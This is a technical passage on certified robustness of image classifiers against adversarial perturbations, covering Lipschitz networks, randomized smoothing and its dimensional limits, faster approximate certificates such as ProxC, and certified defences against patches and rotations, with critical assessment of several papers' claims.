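The gain is largest at the largest radius. Without the generated images, making the model bigger eventually lowered certified accuracy because the model overfitted the training images. With the generated images, a 512-million-parameter model reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. These results are not comparable with the ℓ∞ figures above, because on a CIFAR-10 image the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 has a radius of about 0.65/255.

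Data and training also matter more than the type of layer. When trained with generated images, networks using seven different ways of constraining the layers reached certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at a radius of 36/255. One of these methods, based on the Cayley transform, reached 61.4% in its original 2021 form, with a smaller network and no generated images.

More training data improves certified accuracy, but it isn't enough on its own. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points. At that rate, gaining twenty points would take sixteen times the data.

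### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from requiring robustness and part from requiring a proof of it. De Palma's comparison of teachers and students isolates the second part, since both have the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 88.23% for the teacher and 81.55% for the student at 2/255, and 78.16% and 55.13% at 8/255. The teacher was also more accurate under attack at 8/255, with 41.62% against the student's 36.80%. A network of this size can therefore be more accurate than the student and, judging by attacks, more robust, but no verifier can prove that robustness.

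In principle, a certifiable classifier need not lose accuracy if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every image of class A is at least 2r from every image of class B. Let a(x) and b(x) be the distances from x to the nearest image of A and of B. The score (b(x) − a(x))/2 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It is at least r on every image of A and at most −r on every image of B, so its sign classifies every image correctly with certified radius r.

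Neural networks can come close to such a function. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant, provided that the layers add their inputs to their outputs. It is unknown whether this also holds for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes. The proof also does not show whether training can find the right weights from a limited number of images.

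Interval training itself seems to cause much of the problem. De Palma cites research showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more than those trained with intervals, and suspects that ReLU networks have "fundamental limitations" at 8/255. SortNet's higher certified accuracy at 8/255 supports that suspicion, but a result from one specialised architecture is not conclusive.

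Within a given method, training for a larger radius still lowers clean accuracy. A two-billion-parameter LipNeXt design had a clean accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet when trained for a radius of 36/255, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Some loss at large radii is unavoidable, because perturbations can change what an image shows. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would still classify about 90% of attacked images correctly. The best certified accuracy in the table above is 40.39%, so ambiguous images can account for only a small part of the shortfall.

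## Randomized smoothing

Unlike most methods described so far, which need the network's weights and depend on its architecture, randomized smoothing needs only the model's predictions. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and counts the predicted classes, so it works for any classifier that can be queried, however large. The certificate applies to a new classifier that returns the most common of these predictions, not to the original model.

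Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind using differential privacy, a theory of protecting personal data by adding noise. They used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Bai Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius for the same classifiers, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius provable from the counts alone.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

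Let f be the base classifier and η a list of random numbers, one for each coordinate of the input. Each comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class that f(x + η) returns most often.

Call this class A, its probability p_A, and the probability of the runner-up p_B. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that g(x + δ) is still A whenever the ℓ2 length of δ is less than

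R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into the matching t. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53.

The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, most programs estimate only p_A and use the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42.

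### Why a half-space is the worst case

In the proof for two classes, we fix a perturbation δ. We know only that the base classifier f returns A with probability p_A under noise around x, so we look for the worst case: among all classifiers with that property, the one that returns A least often under noise around x + δ.

Let t be the distance from x to a point z, measured along the direction of δ. The Gaussian density around x + δ, divided by the density around x, equals

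exp(‖δ‖(t − ‖δ‖/2)/σ²)

at z. This ratio depends only on t and grows with it. The worst classifier must return A on a region that has probability p_A around x and as little probability as possible around x + δ. It should therefore fill the region with the points where the ratio is lowest, which are those with the smallest t. That region is a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other region with the same p_A leaves out part of the half-space and makes up for it with points beyond the boundary. Those points are just as probable around x as the ones they replace, but more probable around x + δ. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

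Under noise around x, t is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Under noise around x + δ, the mean of t is ‖δ‖, and the worst classifier returns A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The guaranteed minimum probability of class A is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, this minimum is about 60% for a perturbation of length 0.3 and 50% at 0.42. At 0.5 it is about 44%, so the bound no longer guarantees that the smoothed classifier predicts A.

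The noise is far longer than the perturbations it protects against. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194. But the proof depends only on the noise's component along the perturbation δ, and that component has a typical size of 0.5.

Two other groups later proved the result in the form of a Lipschitz bound. Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance that x moves, no matter how abruptly the base classifier changes.

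### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call R tight because the smoothed version of the half-space classifier does change its answer just beyond it.

A linear base classifier reaches this worst case. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), the input (1, 1) lies 1.4 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, p_A is Φ(1.4/0.5) = Φ(2.8), or 0.9974, so R is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4, which equals the distance to the boundary.

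For a neural network, the true distance may be much larger than R, because R depends only on σ and p_A, even when the base classifier's decision regions look nothing like half-spaces.

### From counts to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as A.
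2. Draw fresh noise for a much larger sample, usually 100,000 copies, and count how many of them the base classifier puts in class A.
3. Compute a one-sided lower confidence bound on p_A from that count, with a chosen error probability α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample must be fresh because a small first sample tends to over-represent the class it selects, so counting the same copies again would make p_A look too high. With α = 0.001, the probability of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for any given input, so a test on 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates.

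Suppose the classifier labels 80,400 of 100,000 noisy copies as A. The lower bound is then 0.800, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.42. With only 1,000 copies, 804 of them labeled A, the bound would be about 0.76 and the radius about 0.36.

Sampling also puts a hard limit on the radius. Even if all n copies come back as A, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n). The limits for α = 0.001 are:

| Copies, all in class A | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
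|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

These limits apply even to a classifier that returns A for every input, whose true radius is infinite. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies.

Predicting an image's class takes far less computation than certifying the prediction. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image but 0.15 seconds to predict its class from 100 noisy copies. The program abstains when no class has a clear enough lead, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

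The certificate does not prevent an attacker from making the program abstain. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can push p_A down to barely more than one half. The smoothed classifier's answer is still A, as the theorem guarantees, but a finite sample can't confirm it, so the program abstains.

### Making the base classifier cope with noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the classifier classifies noisy images correctly, which ordinary networks don't. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared smoothing with and without noise in training at σ = 0.5. At a radius of 0, which requires only that the right class has a probability above one half, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.4% without noise in training and 63.4% with it. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4%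 and 56.5%.

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with the same noise that they later used for certification. They tested 500 ImageNet photographs:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

No other method had produced certificates for full-size ImageNet images at the time. More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but destroys detail the network uses. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, that radius is at most 0.95, so certifying a radius of 1.0 requires a higher σ, even if accuracy falls.

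The paper also lists a certified accuracy of 19% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5. This is probably a mistake, because 100,000 copies can't certify a radius above 1.91 at that noise level under the same limit. The result presumably belongs to σ = 1.0.

At a radius of 1, these 2019 results are still well above the 22.4% certified accuracy of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, but certifying each image took 100,000 runs of the network.

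Training on noisy images takes time and lowers clean accuracy. Denoised smoothing avoids this by placing a denoiser, a model that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so the two models together can serve as f. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise, so an existing one can be used, and neither it nor the classifier needs further training.

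Like denoised smoothing, many of the defences that attackers broke in 2018 cleaned up the input before classifying it. But smoothing counts the whole pipeline's answers under random noise, and its proof holds even if an attacker can find a gradient through the denoiser.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested both approaches on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 53.61% for a ResNet-50 trained with noise and 55.23% for a diffusion model followed by a large vision transformer. At a radius of 0.75, the accuracies were 41.12% and 48.19%. The difference can't all be attributed to the denoiser, because the transformer is a stronger classifier and classified 10,000 noisy copies of each image instead of 2,000.

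Other improvements change the base classifier or the noise. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, ordinary smoothing with noise added during training certified 45.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 34.6% at 1.0. Averaging several networks raised these figures to 50.1% and 39.6%. UCAN, a 2025 method that adds different amounts of noise to different coordinates, reached 58.9% and 50.1%. Its radii may not be directly comparable with the others, because Gaussian noise of unequal strength certifies an ellipsoid, and the coordinate with the least noise determines the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it.

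### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink on large images

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, and the largest ℓ∞ ball inside it has a radius smaller by a factor of √d. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. In 2020, three groups showed that for ℓ∞ no choice of noise avoids this factor of √d.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof for noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates and symmetric around zero, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates.

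Suppose x is at the origin and S is the sum of the d noise values. The base classifier returns A when the coordinates of its input sum to at most s, where s is chosen so that S ≤ s with probability p_A. The standard deviation of S is σ√d, because independent noise values partly cancel. An attacker who adds ε to every coordinate raises the sum by εd, with no cancellation. The smoothed classifier changes its answer once εd exceeds s, so no certificate can cover an ℓ∞ radius larger than s/d.

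It remains to bound s. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random number can fall far from its mean. For a symmetric S, it gives 1 − p_A ≤ dσ²/(2s²), which rearranges to s ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)). Dividing by d shows that the ℓ∞ radius is at most

σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

With p_A = 0.8, this bound is 1.58σ/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.5, that is 0.0020, or about half of one of the 256 levels. Gaussian noise certifies 0.84σ/√d, so a better distribution could at most double the radius. Certifying a change of 8 levels would require σ to be at least 7.7, which would make the image unrecognisable, since the whole range of a pixel is 1.

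A different kind of noise could still help if networks classified inputs more accurately under it, because p_A would then be higher at the same σ. Kumar and colleagues tested noise distributions of several shapes on CIFAR-10 and found almost no difference in how often the base classifier returned the correct class.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the coordinates are independent. They prove that any noise giving an ℓ∞ radius of ε for all base classifiers must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d in 99% of the pixels.

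Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) show in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that a certificate based only on the probabilities of the labels can't give a useful certified accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. This holds for every smoothing distribution, even one that changes from input to input.

The choice of noise strongly affects certified accuracy for ℓ1, which measures a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes. At an ℓ1 radius of 4.0 on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 14% to 25% by replacing Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails, with uniform noise. Training the network to make stable predictions under noise raised it further, to 39%.

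### Using more than one probability

These limits apply to certificates that use only label probabilities. The proof by Kumar and colleagues uses a classifier that just adds up the pixels. This classifier has the same p_A as a real network but otherwise doesn't resemble one, so more information about the base classifier could rule it out.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the weakness lies in the certificates and that smoothed classifiers may be far more robust than the certificates prove. An extreme example is a base classifier that always returns class A, smoothed with noise drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. Moving the input moves the ball, and a certificate based on that noise alone must allow for the base classifier returning another class at every point outside the original ball. In high dimensions, most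 of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so even a small shift leaves little overlap. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, a shift of one tenth of the radius leaves the two balls sharing about 0.6% of their volume. The certificate then guarantees only a 0.6% probability for A, although the true probability is 100%.

Real networks show signs of the same problem. If class A occupied the half-space that the certificate assumes, enlarging the ball would make A less frequent. Ettedgui and colleagues enlarged it slightly for three CIFAR-10 models and found that the probability of A rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. For those images, a certificate computed from more information could guarantee more robustness. They also show that the certificate can get arbitrarily close to the true robustness if the base classifier is probed with enough different noise distributions.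 But the number of distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes the general method infeasible for images.

Sampling from a second noise distribution can tighten the certificate. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures how often the base classifier is right under the usual noise and under noise of limited length. If the classifier is always right under the limited noise, it can't be the worst-case half-space classifier, whose boundary would pass close to x and put many of those samples in the wrong class too.

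Under that assumption, and for large enough d, the ℓ2 radius is provably at least 0.02σ√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.5, this bound is 3.9, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 2.5 levels. Since the ℓ2 bound grows in proportion to √d, the corresponding ℓ∞ radius no longer shrinks on larger images. The proof needs a variant of Gaussian noise that puts more weight near the center. With ordinary Gaussian noise, the same assumption can't give a radius that grows like √d.

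In practice, sampling removes most of the advantage. Even if 50,000 copies with the shorter noise are all classified correctly, they show only that the classifier is right at least 99.98% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is enough to prevent the radius from growing with √d. With the same total number of copies, certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% for a network trained with noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods still does as well or slightly better.

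Another approach reduces the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first projects the image onto a smaller set of directions that capture most of the variation in the data. A perturbation along a discarded direction then has no effect, so the certified set extends indefinitely in those directions. This greatly increases the set's volume, but the radius of the largest ball inside it still depends on the remaining directions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and uses this to derive an ℓ2 radius for the full image.

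### Fewer runs of the network

Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies means running the network 100,000 times, and some of those runs are unnecessary. A confidence sequence is a bound that stays valid however often the program checks it, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, Václav Voráček's confidence-sequence method cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds without weakening the guarantee. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 45.6%, practically the same as the 45.4% of ordinary smoothing.

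Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, Lin and colleagues' method, takes only 10.8 seconds. It runs the network once and uses calculus to estimate how noise would affect the class scores. It treats every layer but the last as linear near the image, which makes the spread of the scores approximately Gaussian. It then replaces this spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of class probabilities, draws 100,000 samples from it and applies the usual confidence bound. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, the method cut the time for one CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4.

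Lin and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that the results are formal guarantees. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, their method reports a certified accuracy of 85.4% at a radius of 0, while direct sampling gives 8.4%. Direct sampling with 100,000 noisy copies of each image measures p_A almost exactly, so on most images the approximation assigns the correct class a probability above one half when the network under real noise does not.

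The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. A separate theorem bounds the error from replacing the Gaussian spread, but only when that spread is small, and there is no bound on the error from treating the layers as linear. The linear approximation is meant for short noise vectors, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length about 28. The method therefore gives fast estimates of robustness, which should not count towards certified accuracy.

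### A guarantee that holds on average

ProxC, short for "proxy certificate", also saves most of the computation, though Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off. After a one-time calibration, it runs the network on one noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the predicted class scores above a threshold λ. The predicted class comes from a vote over 50 other noisy copies, so the total is 51 runs per image, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary smoothing certificate in their experiments.

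The program chooses the threshold λ using a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled images. It first runs the full smoothing certificate once on each image. Only images that fail this certificate can lead to a false approval, where ProxC approves a prediction that an attack has changed. The program then chooses the lowest λ at which ProxC approves few enough of the failed images.

The limit on false approvals in calibration must allow for an attacker, who can also raise the chance of approval. The half-space argument bounds this increase. To keep false approvals at or below 5% after a perturbation of length r, the rate on clean calibration images must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, that is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% at 0.5. At 0.75 it is 0.08%, which 500 images can't establish, because the calibration rule adds one failure to the count and so can't give a rate below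 1/501, or about 0.2%.

The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 follow this pattern. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing: certified | ProxC: approved | Smoothing: certified and correct | ProxC: approved and correct | ProxC: false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06 | 56.11 | 56.08 | 48.53 | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 64.91 | 46.29 | 53.61 | 41.70 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 54.65 | 29.01 | 47.62 | 28.04 | 0.26 |

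ProxC has no result for this network at a radius of 0.75, but a version that samples heavily during calibration reaches it. With the vision transformer and 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image, that version approved 38.9% of images at this radius, compared with 59.8% for ordinary smoothing.

With ordinary smoothing, the chance that the program issues a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each image. ProxC guarantees only that, averaged over future inputs, calibration sets and random noise, at most 5% of inputs will be approved after an attack has changed their prediction. An approval therefore proves nothing about the particular image that received it. The chance of a false approval can be far above 5% for some images and for whole classes, especially rare ones. An unlucky calibration set can also push the overall rate above 5%.

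The 5% is a share of all inputs, including those that ProxC rejects. At a radius of 0.14, ProxC approves 56% of images, so the guarantee would allow almost 9% of approvals to be false. At 0.5, ProxC approves 29%, and the guarantee would allow 17% of approvals to be false. The measured rates were lower, about 4% and 1% of approvals.

ProxC can also serve as a first stage, with the full certificate run only on the images it rejects. This combination approved 72.35% of images at a radius of 0.14, slightly more than ordinary smoothing, and used an average of 829 runs per image instead of 2,000. The combined system still has only the weaker guarantee, because the images that ProxC approves never go through the full certificate.

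Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate. The guarantee also requires that the clean images come from the same source as the calibration set. If an attacker can choose the original photograph as well as alter it, the 5% limit no longer applies, because the attacker can search for images that ProxC wrongly approves and submit only those.

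## Certificates for patches, rotations, text and prompts

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates described so far cover small changes to an input. A sticker on a road sign, a tilted camera or an extra sentence in a prompt makes a change that is large in either norm but limited in some other way. A certificate for such an attack has to use that other limit.

### Voting over bands of the image

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses one small region of the image and can change its pixels in any way. A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image contains 75 numbers, and changing each by the full range gives an ℓ2 length of √75, or about 8.7. No ℓ2 certificate described above has a radius near that, but the other 999 pixels do not change.

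*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple attacks broke most existing patch defences, which tried to clean up the image before classifying it. The paper also introduced the first certified defence against patches, using interval bounds. A 5 × 5 patch fits on a CIFAR-10 picture in 28 × 28 = 784 places, and the bounds have to hold for each of them. Certified accuracy was 30.3% and clean accuracy was 47.8%.

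Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, replaced the bounds with a count of votes. Their base classifier sees only a vertical band of the image, four pixels wide, with the rest blanked out. The band can start at any of the 32 columns, wrapping around at the edge, and the classifier casts one vote for each position. A patch five pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so at least 24 votes cannot change.

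In the worst case, the patch moves eight votes from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes therefore certifies the prediction, and a lead of exactly 16 is enough if the tie-breaking rule favors the winner. If 25 bands vote for "ship" and 7 for "truck", the worst patch leaves "ship" ahead by 17 to 15. If the vote is 24 to 8, the patch can force a tie.

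The shape of the visible region affects how often the patch touches it. A band contains 128 pixels, and the patch touches a quarter of the bands. If the classifier instead saw 128 pixels scattered at random, at least one would lie in the patch about 96% of the time, which is too often for any vote to be certified. A 12 × 12 block also has a one-in-four chance of touching the patch, but Levine and Feizi found that bands gave slightly better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

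Because there are only 32 bands, the program can classify all of them instead of sampling, so the certificate has no probability of error. Counting every band also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven percentage points over random sampling. The final certified accuracy was 57.6%, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On ImageNet, with a 42 × 42 patch, certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%.

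Two patches of width five in different places can touch 16 of the 32 bands, so even a unanimous vote could become a tie. A single patch 14 pixels wide touches 17 bands, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. A faint change to the whole image touches every band, so the certificate does not cover ℓ∞ attacks. In a test with such an attack, the band classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

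### Two rounds of masks

A classifier given only a narrow band of the image loses accuracy on detailed photographs. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides a small part of the image from an ordinary classifier. If a mask covers the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, but the defender does not know which mask covers the patch.

For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 photograph, PatchCleanser uses 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, placed so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. It classifies the image under each mask. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns that class. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, adds a second mask at each position in turn and classifies the image again. If the prediction never changes, PatchCleanser returns it. If it changes, PatchCleanser discards it and tries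 the next one. If it discards them all, it returns the majority class.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a ship makes the classifier label 34 of the masked images "truck". Of the other two, it labels one "ship" and one "plane". The mask that gives "ship" covers the patch, so adding a second mask only hides more of a clean image, and the label stays "ship". The mask that gives "plane" leaves part of the patch visible. Adding a second mask that covers the patch changes the label to "ship", so PatchCleanser discards "plane".

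This reasoning works for every possible patch if the classifier is right on the clean image under every pair of masks. There are 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, so a certificate requires 666 correct predictions. Classifying a clean image usually takes only the 36 single-mask predictions.

The results for a vision transformer on ImageNet show how certified accuracy depends on the attacker's options. The last two rows come from a sample of 500 images, on which certified accuracy against one square patch covering 1% of the image was 68.2%.

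| Patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the pixels | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% (32 × 32) | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 64 × 64 | 46.1% |
| One square, 112 × 112 | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

Clean accuracy with the 2% masks was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. The best earlier certified accuracy for a 2% patch was 26.0%. Xiang and colleagues showed that six shapes are enough to cover the thousands of possible rectangles, from 1 × 224 to 224 × 1. Two patches are harder because a certificate requires correct predictions under every combination of four masks, and 36 masks would give 82,251 such combinations.

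The guarantee covers only patches up to the assumed size. The masks in the example start 33 pixels apart, so the first covers columns 0 to 63 and the second covers columns 33 to 96. A patch in columns 32 to 64 is 33 pixels wide, one more than the limit, and neither mask covers all of it. Overestimating the patch size is safer. If the defender assumes four times the true area, certified accuracy falls but clean accuracy barely changes.

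### Warning instead of correcting

A system that can hand difficult images to a person may only need to detect a patch. It can compare the unmasked prediction with each of the 36 masked ones and raise a warning if any differ. If the classifier is right on a clean image under each mask, no patch can cause an error without a warning, because the prediction will still be correct under the mask that covers the patch. This certificate requires 36 correct predictions instead of 666. With the same masks and a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% for detection. However, an attacker can make the system raise a warning whenever they like.

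A wrong prediction under any mask prevents this certificate. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCert, which allows wrong predictions made with low confidence. HiCert also raises a warning when any masked prediction has low confidence. When a mask covers the patch, the classifier predicts either the true class, which differs from the attacker's class, or a class with low confidence. Either result triggers a warning. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, certified accuracy came within 0.1 points of clean accuracy, compared with a gap of 9.1 points for the previous best method, but HiCert raises more warnings on clean images.

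*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy for correcting the prediction, 75.5% for a 2% patch with only one round of masks, but this figure needs more caution. Exactly six masks cover each possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that class, and otherwise it returns the majority class. The theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this voting rule withstands an attacker. The patch is still visible under all the other masks and can affect their votes. If the six covering masks and one other mask all produce votes for the true class, that class has seven votes, the rule for six no longer applies to it, and a wrong majority can win.

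The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, but it is close to what others report for detection, which also needs only one round. Lyu and colleagues report that a better training method raised certified accuracy for double masking to 64.9%. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies a weaker property, that the true class stays among the k highest-scoring classes. Its method still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples when the patch was 96 pixels wide.

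### When the image arrives with a patch already on it

A deployed system may receive an image that already has a patch. The patch set is symmetric, like a norm ball, so a certificate for the received image would guarantee that the classifier gives the original the same label.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the usual masking certificate always fails when a patch has changed the prediction for a certifiable image and the true label is unknown. Without the label, the program has to check that the masked predictions match the unmasked one. The mask that covers the patch restores the original class, so the predictions disagree and the check fails. PatchCleanser may still return the right class, but it can't certify it.

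MRCert searches for a mask to apply first, such that adding any three more does not change the prediction. The first mask removes the existing patch, and the other three allow for a second patch anywhere else. The proof assumes the received image has at most one harmful patch. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs with 16 × 16 patches, MRCert returned the right class with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the classifier. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them.

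For the same patch size, certified accuracy on clean images was 57.8% for MRCert and 63.5% for PatchCURE. For 38.7% of the images, MRCert guarantees a certificate for the clean image and for every version with one patch. For 32 × 32 patches, that share is 15.6%.

### A few pixels, changed a little

Some attackers can change only a few parts of an input, and only by a limited amount. In a social network, for example, someone may control several accounts and alter their profiles slightly. Blanking out whole accounts or pixels protects against unlimited changes to them, which is more protection than this kind of attack requires. Adding noise everywhere also damages the parts the attacker can't reach.

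Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, add noise to a random selection of pixels or accounts and record which ones they selected. Suppose they select each pixel with probability 0.9 and the attacker changes r pixels. The noise covers all the changed pixels with probability 0.9^r, and the usual Gaussian argument then applies. Otherwise, the proof has to assume that the classifier votes for the wrong class. For one changed pixel, a vote share of 99% gives an ℓ2 radius of 2.15σ, slightly less than the 2.33σ of ordinary Gaussian smoothing. But about a tenth of the pixels get no noise, which can make the classifier more accurate. Once the attacker changes seven pixels, no vote share can guarantee a majority, because 0.9^7 is only 0.48.

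### Rotations and other transformations

If a 224 × 224 picture that is white on the left and black on the right is rotated by one degree, the top of the dividing line moves by about two pixels. The change is hard to notice, but pixels along the line switch between white and black, so its ℓ2 norm is more than 20. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the rotated picture would also include images of almost anything.

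The rotations themselves form a much smaller set. Only the angle varies, so all rotations of an image by up to 30 degrees lie on a single curve in the space of images. A certificate has to cover that curve, and can do so by bounding the pixels or by smoothing.

Bounding each pixel with a separate interval ignores how the pixels' values depend on each other. Suppose a white line one pixel wide on a black background moves to the right by t, where t is between 0 and 1. The pixel it leaves has the value 1 − t and the pixel it enters has the value t. Separate intervals allow both pixels to be black or both to be white, even though their values always sum to 1.

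Mislav Balunović and co-workers kept this connection in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). Their program, DeepG, bounds each pixel's value from above and below by linear functions of the angle. It fits these functions to a sample of angles, then bounds how far the true value can fall outside them at any other angle and shifts them by that amount. A verifier that works with linear bounds, such as DeepPoly, carries them through the network. If the bounds are too loose, DeepG divides the range of angles into smaller pieces, which is practical because there are so few parameters.

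Smoothing can also add noise to a transformation's parameter instead of to individual pixels. In the simplest case, brightness, the noise adds the same random amount to every pixel. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the classifier returns class A 80% of the time under this noise. The formula from the last section gives a radius of 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.084, so the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same when every pixel shifts by up to 21 levels on the 0–255 scale. On a 224 × 224 colour image, that shift has an ℓ2 length of about 33. The factor of √d that makes ℓ∞ certificates so weak doesn't arise, because the noise and the attack both change the image along the same direction. The calculation ignores clipping at black and white.

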